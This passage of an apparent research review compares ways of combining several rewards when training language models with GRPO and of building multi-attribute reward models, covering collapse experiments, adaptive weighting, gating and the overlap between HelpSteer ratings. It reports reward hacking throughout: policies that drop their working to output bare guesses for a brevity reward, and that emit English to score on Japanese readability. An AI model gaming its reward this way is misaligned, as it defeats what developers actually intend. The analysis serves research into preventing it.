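| Qwen3-4B, equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, adaptive weights | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, before training | 8.5 | 19.9 | 68.5 |
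| DeepSeek-Math-7B, equal weights | 15.9 | 97.8 | 97.8 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, adaptive weights | 18.6 | 97.2 | 97.1 |

Equal weights made Qwen3-4B much less accurate than it was before training, but they nearly doubled DeepSeek-Math's accuracy, so a sum doesn't always cause a collapse. The training algorithm matters too, since training Qwen3-4B with PPO on the same sum left its accuracy at 54.3%, close to where it started. These are single runs, so small differences between them mean little.

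The team found a similar problem when it rewarded answers for correctness and for citing the supplied passages. On ELI5, a set of questions that need long answers, equal weights raised Llama 3.1 8B's citation score from 38.9 to 71.7 but lowered its correctness from 21.7 to 14.8. In one example from these experiments, the passages contained the answer, a person's name, but the model wrote a fluent, properly cited description of a government department. On the other question set, ASQA, equal weights improved both scores.

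### Weights that adapt during training

Yuan and colleagues' method, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), keeps the sum but changes its weights as training proceeds. With K rewards, the weight on reward i is

w_i = K · S_i V_i P_i / Σ_j S_j V_j P_j

S_i is larger when the reward's running average is below the average of all the rewards. V_i is larger when the reward varies a lot relative to its average, and P_i is larger when the reward has stopped improving or is falling.

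Suppose the running averages are 0.3 for accuracy and 0.9 each for format and length, all three rewards are binary, and none is changing. With the team's settings for mathematics, S is 2.13 and V is 2.5 for accuracy, S is 0.31 and V is 1.3 for the other two, and P is the same for all three. The weights are then about 2.6 for accuracy and 0.2 each for format and length. A correct answer that fails on format and length earns 2.6, and a wrong answer that satisfies both earns 0.4. With equal weights, they would earn 1 and 2.

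Qwen3-4B gained accuracy this way but lost some format compliance. On AIME, the hardest of the three problem sets, accuracy was 32.0% with adaptive weights and 6.8% with equal ones, but format compliance was 42.7% instead of 93.4%. Yuan and colleagues explain that hard problems need long solutions, which often reach the length limit before the closing tag. If all three scores mattered equally, equal weights would be better for this model, with an average of 75.4 against 66.8. The method's advantage therefore depends on valuing accuracy more than the other two scores.

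A developer who cares more about accuracy could give it a larger fixed weight. The team tried 1.5 for accuracy and 0.75 for each of the others, which raised average accuracy from 37.5% to only 45.9%. These values were a weak test of fixed weights, because [1,0,0] and [0,1,1] both earn 1.5 under them. Adaptive weights that started from the same values reached 57.4%.

The method needs rewards on comparable scales, since it compares their averages. It also gives more weight to low rewards without distinguishing those that are hard to earn from those that are unreliable. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that balancing rewards does not validate them.

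### A model with two rewards

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, use a simple mathematical model to work out when a policy will end up pursuing the easy reward. The model has a primary reward, such as correctness, and an auxiliary reward, such as brevity. Each is 0 or 1. For a single prompt, the policy chooses among three kinds of response, which could be described as follows:

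- An empty response earns neither reward.
- A guess always earns the auxiliary reward, and also earns the primary one with probability η.
- A solution earns both rewards with probability η. Otherwise, it earns the primary reward alone with probability ρ and nothing with probability 1 − ρ.

For η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, a solution earns the primary reward with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.91. Suppose that what the developer really wants is 0.9 times the primary reward plus 0.1 times the auxiliary one. The averages are then:

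| Response | Primary | Auxiliary | Sum | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.19 |
| Solution | 0.91 | 0.10 | 1.01 | 0.83 |

The guess has the higher sum because it always earns its one easy reward, while the solution sometimes earns nothing. Li and colleagues started the policy at 45% solutions, 5% guesses and 50% empty responses. Training on the sum first made solutions more common, since they scored much higher than empty responses. Guesses then came to dominate, and the true reward fell towards 0.19.

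Their first theorem generalises this to any symmetric rule, one whose result doesn't change when the two rewards are swapped. The rule must also give a higher score for one reward than for none, and never lower the score when a response earns another. Under any such rule, if η and ρ are both below 1, GRPO's average updates push the probability of guessing towards 1, whatever the policy's starting point.

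The proof compares a guess with a solution case by case. With probability η, both responses earn both rewards. Otherwise, the guess earns one reward, and the solution earns one only with probability ρ. The guess therefore never scores lower, and its average lead under a plain sum is (1 − η)(1 − ρ), or 0.09 here. Within a GRPO group, a higher reward never lowers a response's advantage, so the guess also has the higher average advantage.

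The theorem describes the limit of infinite training, using average updates instead of sampled ones. In one of the team's calculations, with ρ = 0.5 and η = 0.8, the guess took about a million updates to win. The model also assumes that a guess always earns the auxiliary reward, which is realistic for a length limit but less so for a quality that a reward model has to score.

The policy in this model maximises its reward correctly. The failure arises because the developer adds the two rewards equally while caring much more about one of them. If the true weights are w_P and w_A, a solution is better than a guess only when ρ · w_P is greater than w_A, which can't happen when the weights are equal. Training with the true weights fixes the problem in this example, but it does not work reliably with GRPO.

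### Training for correctness and brevity

Li and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen3-4B on hard mathematics problems with GRPO and no KL penalty. The primary reward was 1 for a correct final answer, and the auxiliary reward was 1 for a response of fewer than 200 tokens. They measured pass@4, the share of 1,498 held-out problems for which at least one of four sampled answers was correct.

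| Reward used in training | pass@4 | Mean length (tokens) | Responses both correct and short |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.076 | 497 | 0.3% |
| Correctness alone | 0.634 | 310 | 11.8% |
| Sum, equal weights | 0.220 | 9 | 20.7% |
| Sum, weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.213 | 9 | 20.0% |
| Minimum of the two | 0.219 | 9 | 20.5% |
| Each reward normalised separately | 0.217 | 9 | 20.2% |
| Brevity counts only if correct | 0.581 | 175 | 33.2% |

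The policies whose responses averaged nine tokens had learned to state an answer without any working. About 21% of the equal-weights policy's individual responses were correct, almost the same as its 22% pass@4, so its four attempts at each problem must mostly have been the same guess.

All of these policies scored higher than the untrained model, but that model probably ran out of room on most problems, since responses were limited to 512 tokens and its responses averaged 497. In a programming experiment by Li and colleagues, training on the sum did make the policy worse than it was before training. They gave Qwen3-4B one reward for code that passed all tests and another for code that ran in under 60 milliseconds. Its pass@4 was 0.459 before training, 0.593 after training on correctness alone and 0.350 after training on the sum.

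Giving brevity a tenth of the total weight made no difference in the mathematics experiment, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose that none of eight responses is correct and two are short. The short ones earn 0.1 and the other six earn 0, so the mean is 0.025 and the standard deviation is 0.043. The short responses then get an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58. A brevity weight of 0.001 would give exactly the same advantages, so on problems that the policy can't yet solve, brevity has its full effect however small its weight. In the two-reward model, when ρ was 0.2 or less, the guess won even when the auxiliary weight was a thousandth of the primary one.

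The effect of a small weight also depends on the model being trained. In another experiment, the team used a deliberately flawed auxiliary reward that gave credit for negative final answers, although only about 5% of the problems had a negative answer. With a weight of 0.1 on this reward, Qwen3-4B reached a pass@4 of 0.616, close to the 0.634 from correctness alone. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B fell to 0.040.

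A variant called Dr. GRPO subtracts the group's mean but doesn't divide by its standard deviation. In the two-reward model, this makes a small auxiliary weight safe if it is less than ρ times the primary weight. The main experiments tested the variant only with equal weights, which led to the same collapse, so they don't show whether small weights would have worked.

In this experiment, taking the lower of the two rewards gave a long correct solution zero, the same as a wrong answer. This method seems to strictly enforce what supporters of the first view want, which is a policy that satisfies every attribute. But the policy could earn a reward only by being correct in fewer than 200 tokens, and a bare guess was an easy way to do that occasionally. Taking the minimum of graded scores might work better, since a solution slightly over the limit could still earn some reward.

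### Normalising each reward separately

There is a good argument for the other rule that failed. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) shows that when GRPO adds rewards, those that vary more have more influence. If two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their sum has a standard deviation of √26, or about 5.10. The advantage then has a correlation of 1/5.10 = 0.20 with the first reward and 5/5.10 = 0.98 with the second. The policy would learn mostly from the second, even if the developer considered both equally important.

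MO-GRPO normalises each reward within the group before adding:

advantage = Σ_i (R_i − mean of R_i) / (standard deviation of R_i)

Both correlations in the example become 0.71, and changing the units of a reward no longer affects the result.

Ichihara and colleagues tested this on translation from English into Japanese. The rewards were BLEURT, a learned measure of translation accuracy, and an automatic readability score. Ordinary GRPO raised Llama 3.2 3B's readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered its BLEURT score from 0.65 to 0.60. Some of the trained model's outputs were simple English sentences with no Japanese. GPT-4o-mini, which was not used in training, preferred the trained model to the original in 35.6% of comparisons. MO-GRPO raised both scores by 0.01 or 0.02, and GPT-4o-mini preferred the resulting model to the original in 68.8% of comparisons.

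A reward that gives English text a high score for Japanese readability is flawed, so the sum wasn't the only cause. The team's experiment with Chinese helps to separate the two causes, because repairing the reward removed most of the difference between ordinary GRPO and MO-GRPO. GRPO at first produced output in the wrong language 68.7% of the time, compared with 5.6% for MO-GRPO. When the team added a large penalty for text that wasn't Chinese, GRPO's rate fell to 1.2%. The judge then preferred GRPO's translations to the original model's 71.5% of the time, compared with 74.0% for MO-GRPO.

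*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes almost the same change for a different reason. It points out that ordinary GRPO discards the size of a difference in reward. If one of two responses earns nothing, GRPO gives the other an advantage of 0.71 whether it earns one reward or two. Normalising each reward before adding them gives an advantage of 0.71 for one reward and 1.41 for two. GDPO then normalises the totals across the whole batch, which keeps their size stable as developers add rewards.

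In five training runs on calling software tools, GDPO scored higher than GRPO on both correctness and format. On AIME, with rewards for accuracy and for staying within a length limit, it raised accuracy over GRPO by up to 6.3% for a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and 2.3% for Qwen3-4B. Yuan and colleagues' experiments also support this view. With equal weights, Qwen3-4B's average accuracy fell from 55.9% before training to 52.5% with GDPO and 37.5% with GRPO.

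However, normalisation does not always separate different kinds of success. Liu and colleagues describe a group of three responses in which two earn only the first reward and the third earns only the second. Every total is 1, so GRPO gives each response an advantage of zero. They state that GDPO would give non-zero advantages, but with equal weights its advantages are also zero, because the two sets of normalised rewards are exact opposites and cancel out. Li and colleagues note the same cancellation in one of their proofs.

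In other groups, normalisation can make the easy reward more attractive. Suppose that six of eight responses are correct but long, one is short but wrong, and one is long and wrong:

| Response | Normalised correctness | Normalised brevity | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, long (six) | +0.58 | −0.38 | +0.20 |
| Wrong, short (one) | −1.73 | +2.65 | +0.91 |
| Wrong, long (one) | −1.73 | −0.38 | −2.11 |

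The short wrong answer gets by far the highest advantage because brevity is rare in this group. Ordinary GRPO would have given it the same advantage as the correct answers, +0.38.

Li and colleagues' first theorem does not cover MO-GRPO, because MO-GRPO does not compute advantages from a single total. In their two-reward model, MO-GRPO still ended in guessing when η was low. With ρ = 0.9 and groups of eight, this happened when η was below 0.18. Above 0.18, the outcome depended on where the policy started.

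The mathematics results may therefore differ because the rewards conflicted more strongly in one study than in the other. Li and colleagues set a limit of 200 tokens, well below the average of 310 for the policy trained on correctness alone. Yuan and colleagues allowed 2,800 tokens before reducing the reward, which leaves much more room for an answer to be both correct and short enough.

### Counting the easy reward only when the answer is correct

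Liu and colleagues themselves found that normalisation isn't enough when one reward is much easier to earn than another, because the policy may concentrate on the easy reward whatever the weights are. They recommend a method from earlier work that counts the easy reward only if the hard one reaches a threshold. They report that this improved the prioritised reward more than giving that reward a larger weight did.

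Li and colleagues build their defence, Trust-Anchored Gating (TAG), on the same idea. With R_P for the primary reward and R_A for the auxiliary one, the policy's reward is

R = R_P · (1 + λR_A) / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1, the value used in the experiments, a wrong answer gets 0 whatever its length, a long correct answer gets 0.5, and a short correct answer gets 1. Unlike the minimum rule, this still rewards long correct answers. A second theorem shows that, in the two-reward model, the solution now wins from any starting point as long as ρ is above 0 and η is below 1.

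With Qwen3-4B, TAG shortened responses by 44% compared with training on correctness alone, but its pass@4 was about five percentage points lower, at 0.581. In the programming experiment, it scored 0.595, about the same as training on correctness alone, and its programs ran slightly faster.

TAG also requires a primary reward. To choose it, Li and colleagues train a separate copy of the policy on each reward for 300 steps before the main training, then pick the reward that moved the policy least, measured by KL divergence per token. A policy that games a reward usually diverges a lot because it starts to write text that the original model would almost never produce, such as a bare answer to every problem. For Qwen3-4B, the divergence was 4.18 for brevity and 1.01 for correctness. The procedure selected correctness in every setting they tested.

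Li and colleagues acknowledge that a reward isn't necessarily trustworthy just because it barely moves the policy. It might be too noisy to learn from, and the procedure could then choose it as primary.

### Learned attribute scores

Nearly all the clear failures above involve rewards that a program can check, such as a length limit or a required format. Yuan and colleagues' third experiment is the most relevant to multi-attribute reward models. They used ArmoRM to score responses to HelpSteer2 prompts for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and trained policies with GRPO on either the plain sum of these scores or their adaptive sum. They then used the same ArmoRM attributes to score the policies' answers to prompts from three other collections, on a scale from 0 to 100.

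| Policy and training | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 55.1 | 55.3 | 63.4 | 57.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, equal weights | 78.5 | 77.2 | 81.0 | 78.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, adaptive weights | 79.0 | 77.9 | 81.5 | 79.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 77.3 | 76.4 | 79.5 | 77.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, equal weights | 80.4 | 79.0 | 83.6 | 81.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, adaptive weights | 81.1 | 79.7 | 83.8 | 81.6 |

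The plain sum raised all three scores for both policies, so the policies did not trade one attribute for another. Adaptive weights added only 0.58 points to Qwen3-4B's average and 0.54 to Llama's, in single runs. Yuan and colleagues explain that the three scores are highly correlated and usually improve together, which leaves little imbalance to correct.

This is evidence against the third view for these three attributes, but it isn't evidence that the answers improved. ArmoRM supplied both the training reward and the test scores, so a policy that had learned to exploit its mistakes would also have scored well. The slightly higher scores from adaptive weights could come from slightly more exploitation. The team also left out verbosity and complexity, the two HelpSteer2 attributes most likely to conflict with the others.

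Ichihara and colleagues tested one such conflict, between a learned reward model that gives a single preference score and a separate reward for matching a reference answer's length. The reward model tends to score longer answers higher. Ordinary GRPO raised Llama's preference score from 5.26 to 5.56 and lowered its length reward from 0.42 to 0.37. With MO-GRPO, the scores were 5.28 and 0.42, almost the same as before training. The team considers this the best outcome when two important rewards conflict, but it also means training achieved almost nothing. The experiment had no independent judge, so it's unclear which policy wrote better answers.

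Related evidence comes from image generation, where developers often combine several learned reward models. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, argue that a weighted sum with one target for all prompts pushes some images past the highest score they can legitimately reach. But they also blame weak reward models. One of their reward models predicted human preferences only 60.3% of the time. When they trained an image generator on that model alone, the model's score rose by 7.3% over 400 steps, while the score from a more accurate model fell by 4.4%. A learned reward can therefore fail on its own, which makes it difficult to attribute a failure to the sum.

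Learned attribute scores also differ from the binary rewards in ways that could reduce or worsen the failure. They are graded, so a nearly correct answer can earn partial credit, which may make the policy less likely to stop improving on the hard attribute. But an easy attribute scored by a linear head could keep adding to the total without limit, whereas a format reward stops at 1.

The division in GRPO is a more immediate concern for a developer who subtracts verbosity, as the HelpSteer2 formula does with a weight of −0.4. If the responses to a prompt all score nearly the same on the other attributes, verbosity will determine most of their advantages, however small its weight. Brevity came to dominate under these conditions in Li and colleagues' experiment. No experiment covered in this report trained a policy with GRPO on the HelpSteer2 formula, so the size of the effect is unknown.

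TAG would be hard to apply to such a reward model. Li and colleagues assume that one reward has priority, and leave the case of several equally important rewards to future work. Correctness is the obvious priority for a mathematics problem, but not for a request for a poem or advice. Li and colleagues also measured correctness by checking answers or running tests. With a learned correctness score, wrong answers that the reward model rated correct would pass the gate and also earn the other rewards.

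## Do attribute ratings carry information that one overall judgement lacks?

Zhang and colleagues improved SMORM's preference score by adding attribute ratings to its training, but one of those ratings, helpfulness, is an overall judgement. If the other four mostly repeat it, a policy has to do little more to score well on five heads than on one. A large overlap would also weaken the third view, because attributes that rise and fall together can't increase at one another's expense.

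### How much the ratings overlap

The table combines figures that Wang and colleagues published for HelpSteer and HelpSteer2. HelpSteer had one annotator per response, so only HelpSteer2 has figures for agreement between annotators.

| Rating | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 | Agreement between annotators, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1 | 1 | 0.79 |
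| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.55 |
| Length in characters | 0.20 | 0.08 | – |

The agreement measure is a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a gap of four points counts 16 times as much as a gap of one.

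In HelpSteer2, correctness and helpfulness ratings have a correlation of 0.943, so a straight line fitted to the correctness ratings accounts for 89% of the variance in helpfulness. The line predicts a helpfulness of 3.8 for a response rated 4 on correctness, and 2.0 for a response rated 2. Its typical error is 0.42 points, less than half a step on the scale. The correctness and helpfulness heads therefore learn nearly the same targets, and a policy that scores well on one has little room to improve on the other.

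The original HelpSteer ratings overlap in a similar way. The HelpSteer team predicted helpfulness from the other four attributes and accounted for 73.0% of its variance. Correctness alone has a correlation of 0.8525 with helpfulness and so accounts for 72.7%, which means coherence, complexity and verbosity together add about 0.3 percentage points. The team describes each attribute's contribution as statistically significant, but even a tiny contribution can be significant in a sample of 37,120 responses.

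Some of the overlap probably comes from the annotators rather than the responses. The same person rated all five attributes of a response, so a good first impression could have raised several ratings at once. A rough calculation supports this. If two annotators agree at 0.79, the average of three annotators has a reliability of about 3 × 0.79 / (1 + 2 × 0.79), or 0.92. The averages for helpfulness and correctness could hardly correlate above 0.92 if their errors were independent, even if the two qualities were identical. They correlate at 0.94, which suggests that annotators who misjudged one also misjudged the other.

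NVIDIA's last round of filtering, which removed prompts with large disagreements about helpfulness, supports the same conclusion. Agreement rose from 0.71 to 0.79 on helpfulness and from 0.72 to 0.79 on correctness, but by only 0.01 on complexity and verbosity. Evidently, many of the disagreements about helpfulness also involved correctness.

Verbosity, by contrast, is almost uncorrelated with helpfulness, and annotators agreed on it well enough that noise can't fully explain the low correlation. Verbosity ratings carry information that a helpfulness rating lacks, but that information isn't about quality. The helpfulness ratings in HelpSteer2 also contain little of the length bias that the verbosity ratings were meant to expose, since their correlation with length is only 0.08.

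Coherence lies in between. Responses in HelpSteer2 average 3.64 out of 4 on it, so the ratings vary little, which limits both agreement between annotators and correlation with helpfulness. HelpSteer2 concludes that coherence is no longer difficult for stronger models, and suggests that correctness therefore matters more to helpfulness. As models improve, an attribute can stop distinguishing good answers from bad ones.

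All these correlations describe ordinary responses. A policy in training could learn to write correct but useless answers even if the correlation in the annotated data is high. Part of the remaining 11% of the variance comes from cases like the two answers about the song, which annotators rated equally correct but not equally helpful.

### Five attributes against helpfulness alone

A direct test needs both attribute ratings and comparisons of the same responses. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, released comparisons for the responses rated in HelpSteer2. After rating both responses to a prompt, each annotator chose the better one, marked it as slightly better, better or much better, and explained the choice in writing. The team discarded pairs on which annotators disagreed strongly or had no clear preference overall, leaving 7,118 pairs.

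The preferences correlate at 0.90 with the difference between the two helpfulness ratings. However, annotators still consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. A comparison can therefore reveal differences that are too small to show on a five-point scale.

The written explanations show what went into the overall judgement. A language model classified 77.5% of them as discussing helpfulness, 61.4% correctness, 30.3% coherence, 23.6% verbosity and 8.0% complexity. The annotators had just rated those five attributes, so they may have mentioned them more often than they otherwise would. Even so, an overall preference evidently reflects several attributes already, though it doesn't show how the response did on each one.

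The team then trained reward models on each kind of data, all starting from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct.

| Training | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| Regression on all five attributes | 92.4% |
| Regression on helpfulness alone | 93.0% |
| Bradley–Terry | 91.5% |
| Bradley–Terry, scaled by strength of preference | 92.7% |
| Regression on helpfulness, then scaled Bradley–Terry | 93.7% |

The scaled version of Bradley–Terry training multiplies the loss for each pair by 1, 2 or 3, depending on how much better annotators found the preferred response. It came within 0.3 points of regression on helpfulness. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the data matters little as long as training uses everything the annotators recorded.

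Five ratings per response did no better than one, although the comparison favoured the five because the team chose the weights for combining them by their results on RewardBench itself. The team tried every weight from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1 for each attribute, about four million combinations in all. One of these gives helpfulness a weight of 1 and the other attributes 0, so if learning the other four attributes had made the network's helpfulness score more accurate than 93.0%, the search would have found it.

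This is evidence against both the first and second views, at least for regression on HelpSteer2. The 0.6-point difference is about the size of the standard error, so it doesn't show that the extra attributes did harm. On RewardBench's harder chat questions, the five-attribute model scored slightly higher, at 85.5% to 84.2%.

The best model used both kinds of data. The team first trained it to predict helpfulness, then continued with Bradley–Terry training on the preferences, which brought it to 93.7%. Two further experiments indicate that the comparisons added information the ratings lacked. When the team derived preferences from the existing ratings instead of using the annotators' own, the model scored 92.9%, no improvement on the first stage. Reversing the order of the two stages gave 92.2%. Moving the best model's weights further in the direction of the second stage's changes raised its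 score to 94.1%.

SMORM's gains also came from combining ratings with preferences. Here, combining preferences with only a helpfulness rating gained one point over preferences alone, so SMORM may not have needed its other four attributes. The comparison doesn't settle this, because SMORM trains on both kinds of data at once and the method here does not.

RewardBench also measures small differences between reward models poorly. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, call it "no longer relevant" for the best reward models. Top models score above 95%, and a reward model can get some pairs right without checking the answers. In the mathematics questions, for example, the right and wrong answers are formatted differently.

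### Rewards for a policy

The team also trained Llama 3.1 70B Instruct using its 94.1% model, which returns a single score, as the reward. It tried both PPO and REINFORCE, an older algorithm that needs no value model. With REINFORCE, the policy wrote four responses to each prompt, and the algorithm compared each response's reward with the average of the other three. A separate PPO run used the older five-attribute model from HelpSteer2 as the reward. Arena Hard, in the table below, is a set of 500 difficult requests. GPT-4 Turbo compares the policy's answers with those of an earlier GPT-4.

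| Policy | MT Bench | Arena Hard | Mean length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.22 | 55.7 | 1,729 |
| PPO, five-attribute reward | 8.71 | 49.3 | 1,506 |
| PPO, single-score reward | 8.74 | 58.6 | 1,843 |
| REINFORCE, single-score reward | 8.98 | 85.0 | 2,200 |

Policies trained on the single score did better on both tests, but this isn't a fair comparison of one score with five, because the five-attribute model was a weaker reward model in general. It started from the older Llama 3 70B and reached only 88.8% on RewardBench. The difference between REINFORCE and PPO with the same reward is also much larger than the difference between the two rewards.

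The answer lengths are more suggestive. Answers became 13% shorter with the five-attribute reward and 27% longer with REINFORCE and the single score. Wang and colleagues believe the extra text is useful, because the REINFORCE policy's score also rose from 38.1 to 57.6 on AlpacaEval, a test that corrects for length. They add that all three tests rely on GPT-4 Turbo, which may be too weak to judge answers this good. The REINFORCE policy's scores on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics hardly changed. None of the runs tracked a gold score as the optimisation pressure grew, so it is unclear whether either reward resisted hacking better.

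### Discounting attributes whose ratings are spread out

Attributes could still be worth having if a developer knew which ones to trust. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, propose judging this from the spread of an attribute's ratings. They measure the spread with entropy:

H = −Σ p log p

where p is the share of responses that receive each possible rating. Entropy is zero if every response gets the same rating and highest if all ratings are equally common.

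The attributes are ten safety rules, such as avoiding discrimination and respecting privacy. Llama 3 70B rated the responses in about 70,000 preference pairs on each rule. A rule's accuracy is how often the response that people preferred had the higher rating. Rules with higher entropy were less accurate. The correlation was −0.84 on one of the two source datasets, −0.96 on the other and −0.93 on both together, though each figure rests on only ten rules.

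ENCORE therefore weights each rule in proportion to exp(−H/τ), where H is the entropy of the rule's ratings and τ is set to 2. Suppose one rule gives 90% of responses the top rating and 10% the bottom one, while another spreads its ratings evenly over five values. Their entropies are 0.33 and 1.61, so in a reward with only these two rules, the weights would be 0.66 and 0.34. Unlike a gating network, this method needs no further training.

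The team tested it on the safety questions in RewardBench, with two different 8-billion-parameter starting models.

| Reward model | Skywork start | FsfairX start |
|---|---|---|
| Single score, Bradley–Terry | 82.7% | 79.3% |
| One rule, chosen at random | 76.4% | 78.1% |
| Ten rules, random weights | 84.2% | 80.6% |
| Ten rules, equal weights | 85.5% | 77.7% |
| Ten rules, gate | 86.0% | – |
| Ten rules, entropy weights | 88.5% | 83.1% |

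Entropy weights did best from both starting points. When training started from the Skywork model, most of their advantage over equal weights came from one of the five tasks, which tests whether the reward model scores refusals higher when a request shouldn't be answered. Accuracy on that task was 91.9% with entropy weights and 79.4% with equal weights. On the other four tasks, the difference was at most two points.

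How much the ten rules helped depended on how Li and colleagues combined them. With equal weights, the rules beat the single score when training started from one model and lost to it when training started from the other. The ratings for the rules came from a 70-billion-parameter model, whereas the single score was learned from human preferences, so the source of the labels may explain part of any difference. Averaging ten noisy ratings would also help even if all ten measured the same thing. Li and colleagues didn't train a policy on any of these reward models.

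The entropy result is more convincing than the team's explanation for it. The team argues that widely spread ratings resemble random guesses, and supports this with a theorem that Bradley–Terry training leaves a rule's weight near zero if the rule does not rate preferred responses higher than rejected ones. But that condition describes an uninformative rule, which need not have high entropy. If a rule gave every response a 1, it would have zero entropy, and so the largest weight, but its ratings would be useless for comparing responses. A rule that gave every preferred response a 1 and every rejected response a 0 would always be right, yet it would have the highest possible entropy for two ratings.

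Safety rules may suit entropy weighting. If most responses break no rule, a low rating is rare and probably informative. In HelpSteer2, by contrast, helpfulness and correctness have the widest spread of ratings, with standard deviations of 1.27, while coherence, complexity and verbosity have standard deviations between 0.65 and 0.76. Entropy weights would therefore probably favour the three attributes that are least useful for predicting which response people prefer.

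### From five fixed attributes to yes-or-no principles

NVIDIA's later datasets dropped the five ratings. For *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), annotators instead wrote a paragraph of feedback on each response. NVIDIA used the feedback to train one model that criticises a draft and another that revises it. These models improve answers after training, and the feedback isn't used as a reward.

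For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, annotators compared the same prompts and responses, about 40,000 pairs, and recorded only which response was better, by how much, and why in a sentence or two. They agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.89 after filtering. Reward models trained on these preferences reached 82.4% on RM-Bench. The previous best was about 70%, close to the scores of ArmoRM and NVIDIA's 340B attribute model. This shows that a reward model could improve substantially without attribute ratings, but it doesn't isolate the effect of dropping them, because the new data was also larger and came from specialists in programming, science and 13 languages.

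*RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reintroduced attributes in a different form, by turning the written feedback from HelpSteer3 into yes-or-no judgements called binary flexible feedback. If an annotator wrote that some code should have had more comments, the resulting judgement might be "includes inline comments: no". The reward model reads a prompt, a response and a principle such as "includes inline comments", and predicts whether the response satisfies the principle.

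They give two reasons for replacing a fixed set of rated attributes. The first is that people use five-point scales differently, and agree more easily on whether an answer is concise than on whether it is concise or very concise. The second is that what makes a response good varies with the setting. On some forums the most popular reply is the funniest, while on a mathematics forum it tends to be the most correct.

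A language model, DeepSeek V3, extracted the principles and had to quote the feedback that supported each one. The team removed principles whose quotations did not match the feedback, and the 13.8% that a response satisfied only partly. They also removed every principle called "helpfulness", because it describes the response as a whole. For regression, by contrast, *HelpSteer2-Preference* found that helpfulness was the only rating worth keeping.

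The last filter kept a principle only if every other annotator of the same response had mentioned something similar. The team matched phrases such as "correctness" and "accuracy of information" by comparing their numerical representations. About 100,000 of the original 1.2 million principles passed all the filters, and 1,414 of these were distinct. Annotators who write freely evidently seldom raise the same points, although one who omits a point may still agree with it. The most frequent words were clarity, accuracy and relevance, which are close to the old attributes of coherence and correctness. In a check by three volunteers, the majority agreed with 88.9% of the extracted judgements.

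Wang and colleagues report that reward models trained this way can outperform Bradley–Terry models trained on the same prompts and responses. Their best results were 86.2% on RM-Bench and 81.4% on JudgeBench, another test of picking the correct response. This comparison is better evidence for attributes than the five HelpSteer2 ratings provided, because the data were matched. However, writing a paragraph of feedback takes an annotator more work than choosing between two responses, so the feedback should contain more information whether or not a developer divides it into principles.

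The team also recognised that RM-Bench and JudgeBench mostly test correctness, so they tell us little about other qualities. Their own benchmark, PrincipleBench, has 487 pairs of responses in which only one satisfies a given principle. The principles cover problems such as repetition, irrelevant information and missed requirements. All three annotators had to agree on each judgement.

They argue that naming a specific principle reduces reward hacking, because the reward model no longer has to infer which qualities lay behind a preference. They report that Qwen3-32B, trained with this method, matched or exceeded OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 on three general benchmarks. These results show that the reward can train a good policy, but they don't show that the policy has stopped exploiting errors in the reward. A developer who wants to satisfy several principles at once also still needs a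 rule for combining them.

### An experiment that would decide it

A first test, which would need no new training, is to check whether the ratings for correctness, coherence and verbosity predict which response annotators preferred in HelpSteer2 pairs with equal overall helpfulness ratings. If they do, they contain information about quality that the overall rating missed.

A decisive test would train the same policy separately against three reward models that share a base model and a set of responses. One reward model would learn all five attributes, another only the average helpfulness rating, and the third several annotators' separate helpfulness ratings, to control for the number of labels. The test would then compare the policies' gold scores as the KL divergence grows. If the gold score kept rising for longer only with the five attributes, their ratings would carry information that matters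 for robustness. If the separate helpfulness ratings did just as well, the benefit would come from having more labels. The PPO runs in *HelpSteer2-Preference* come closest to this design, but their two reward models had different base models and different training data.

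## Do the attribute scores make the same mistakes?

Attribute scores protect a policy only if they don't all overrate the same poor responses, even if they carry information that one overall judgement lacks. Suppose each of five scores overrates 10% of responses. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five overrate a given response is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If they always overrate the same responses, the chance is 10%, so five scores protect the policy no better than one.

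Even a small overlap in the scores' mistakes removes most of the protection from using several scores. Suppose that all five scores overrate the same 2% of responses and that their other mistakes are independent. Among 100 sampled responses, the chance that all five scores overrate at least one is then 87%, compared with 0.1% if every mistake is independent. Best-of-n will often choose that response. The risk is higher if a developer adds the scores together, because one large mistake can be enough to get a response chosen.

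### Why heads on one backbone may err together

If the backbone gives a confident false answer almost the same hidden state as a true one, no attribute head can distinguish them. The heads also learn from the same responses, so any kind of response missing from the data is missing for all of them. Some errors also come from the annotators, who seem to have misjudged helpfulness and correctness in the same responses.

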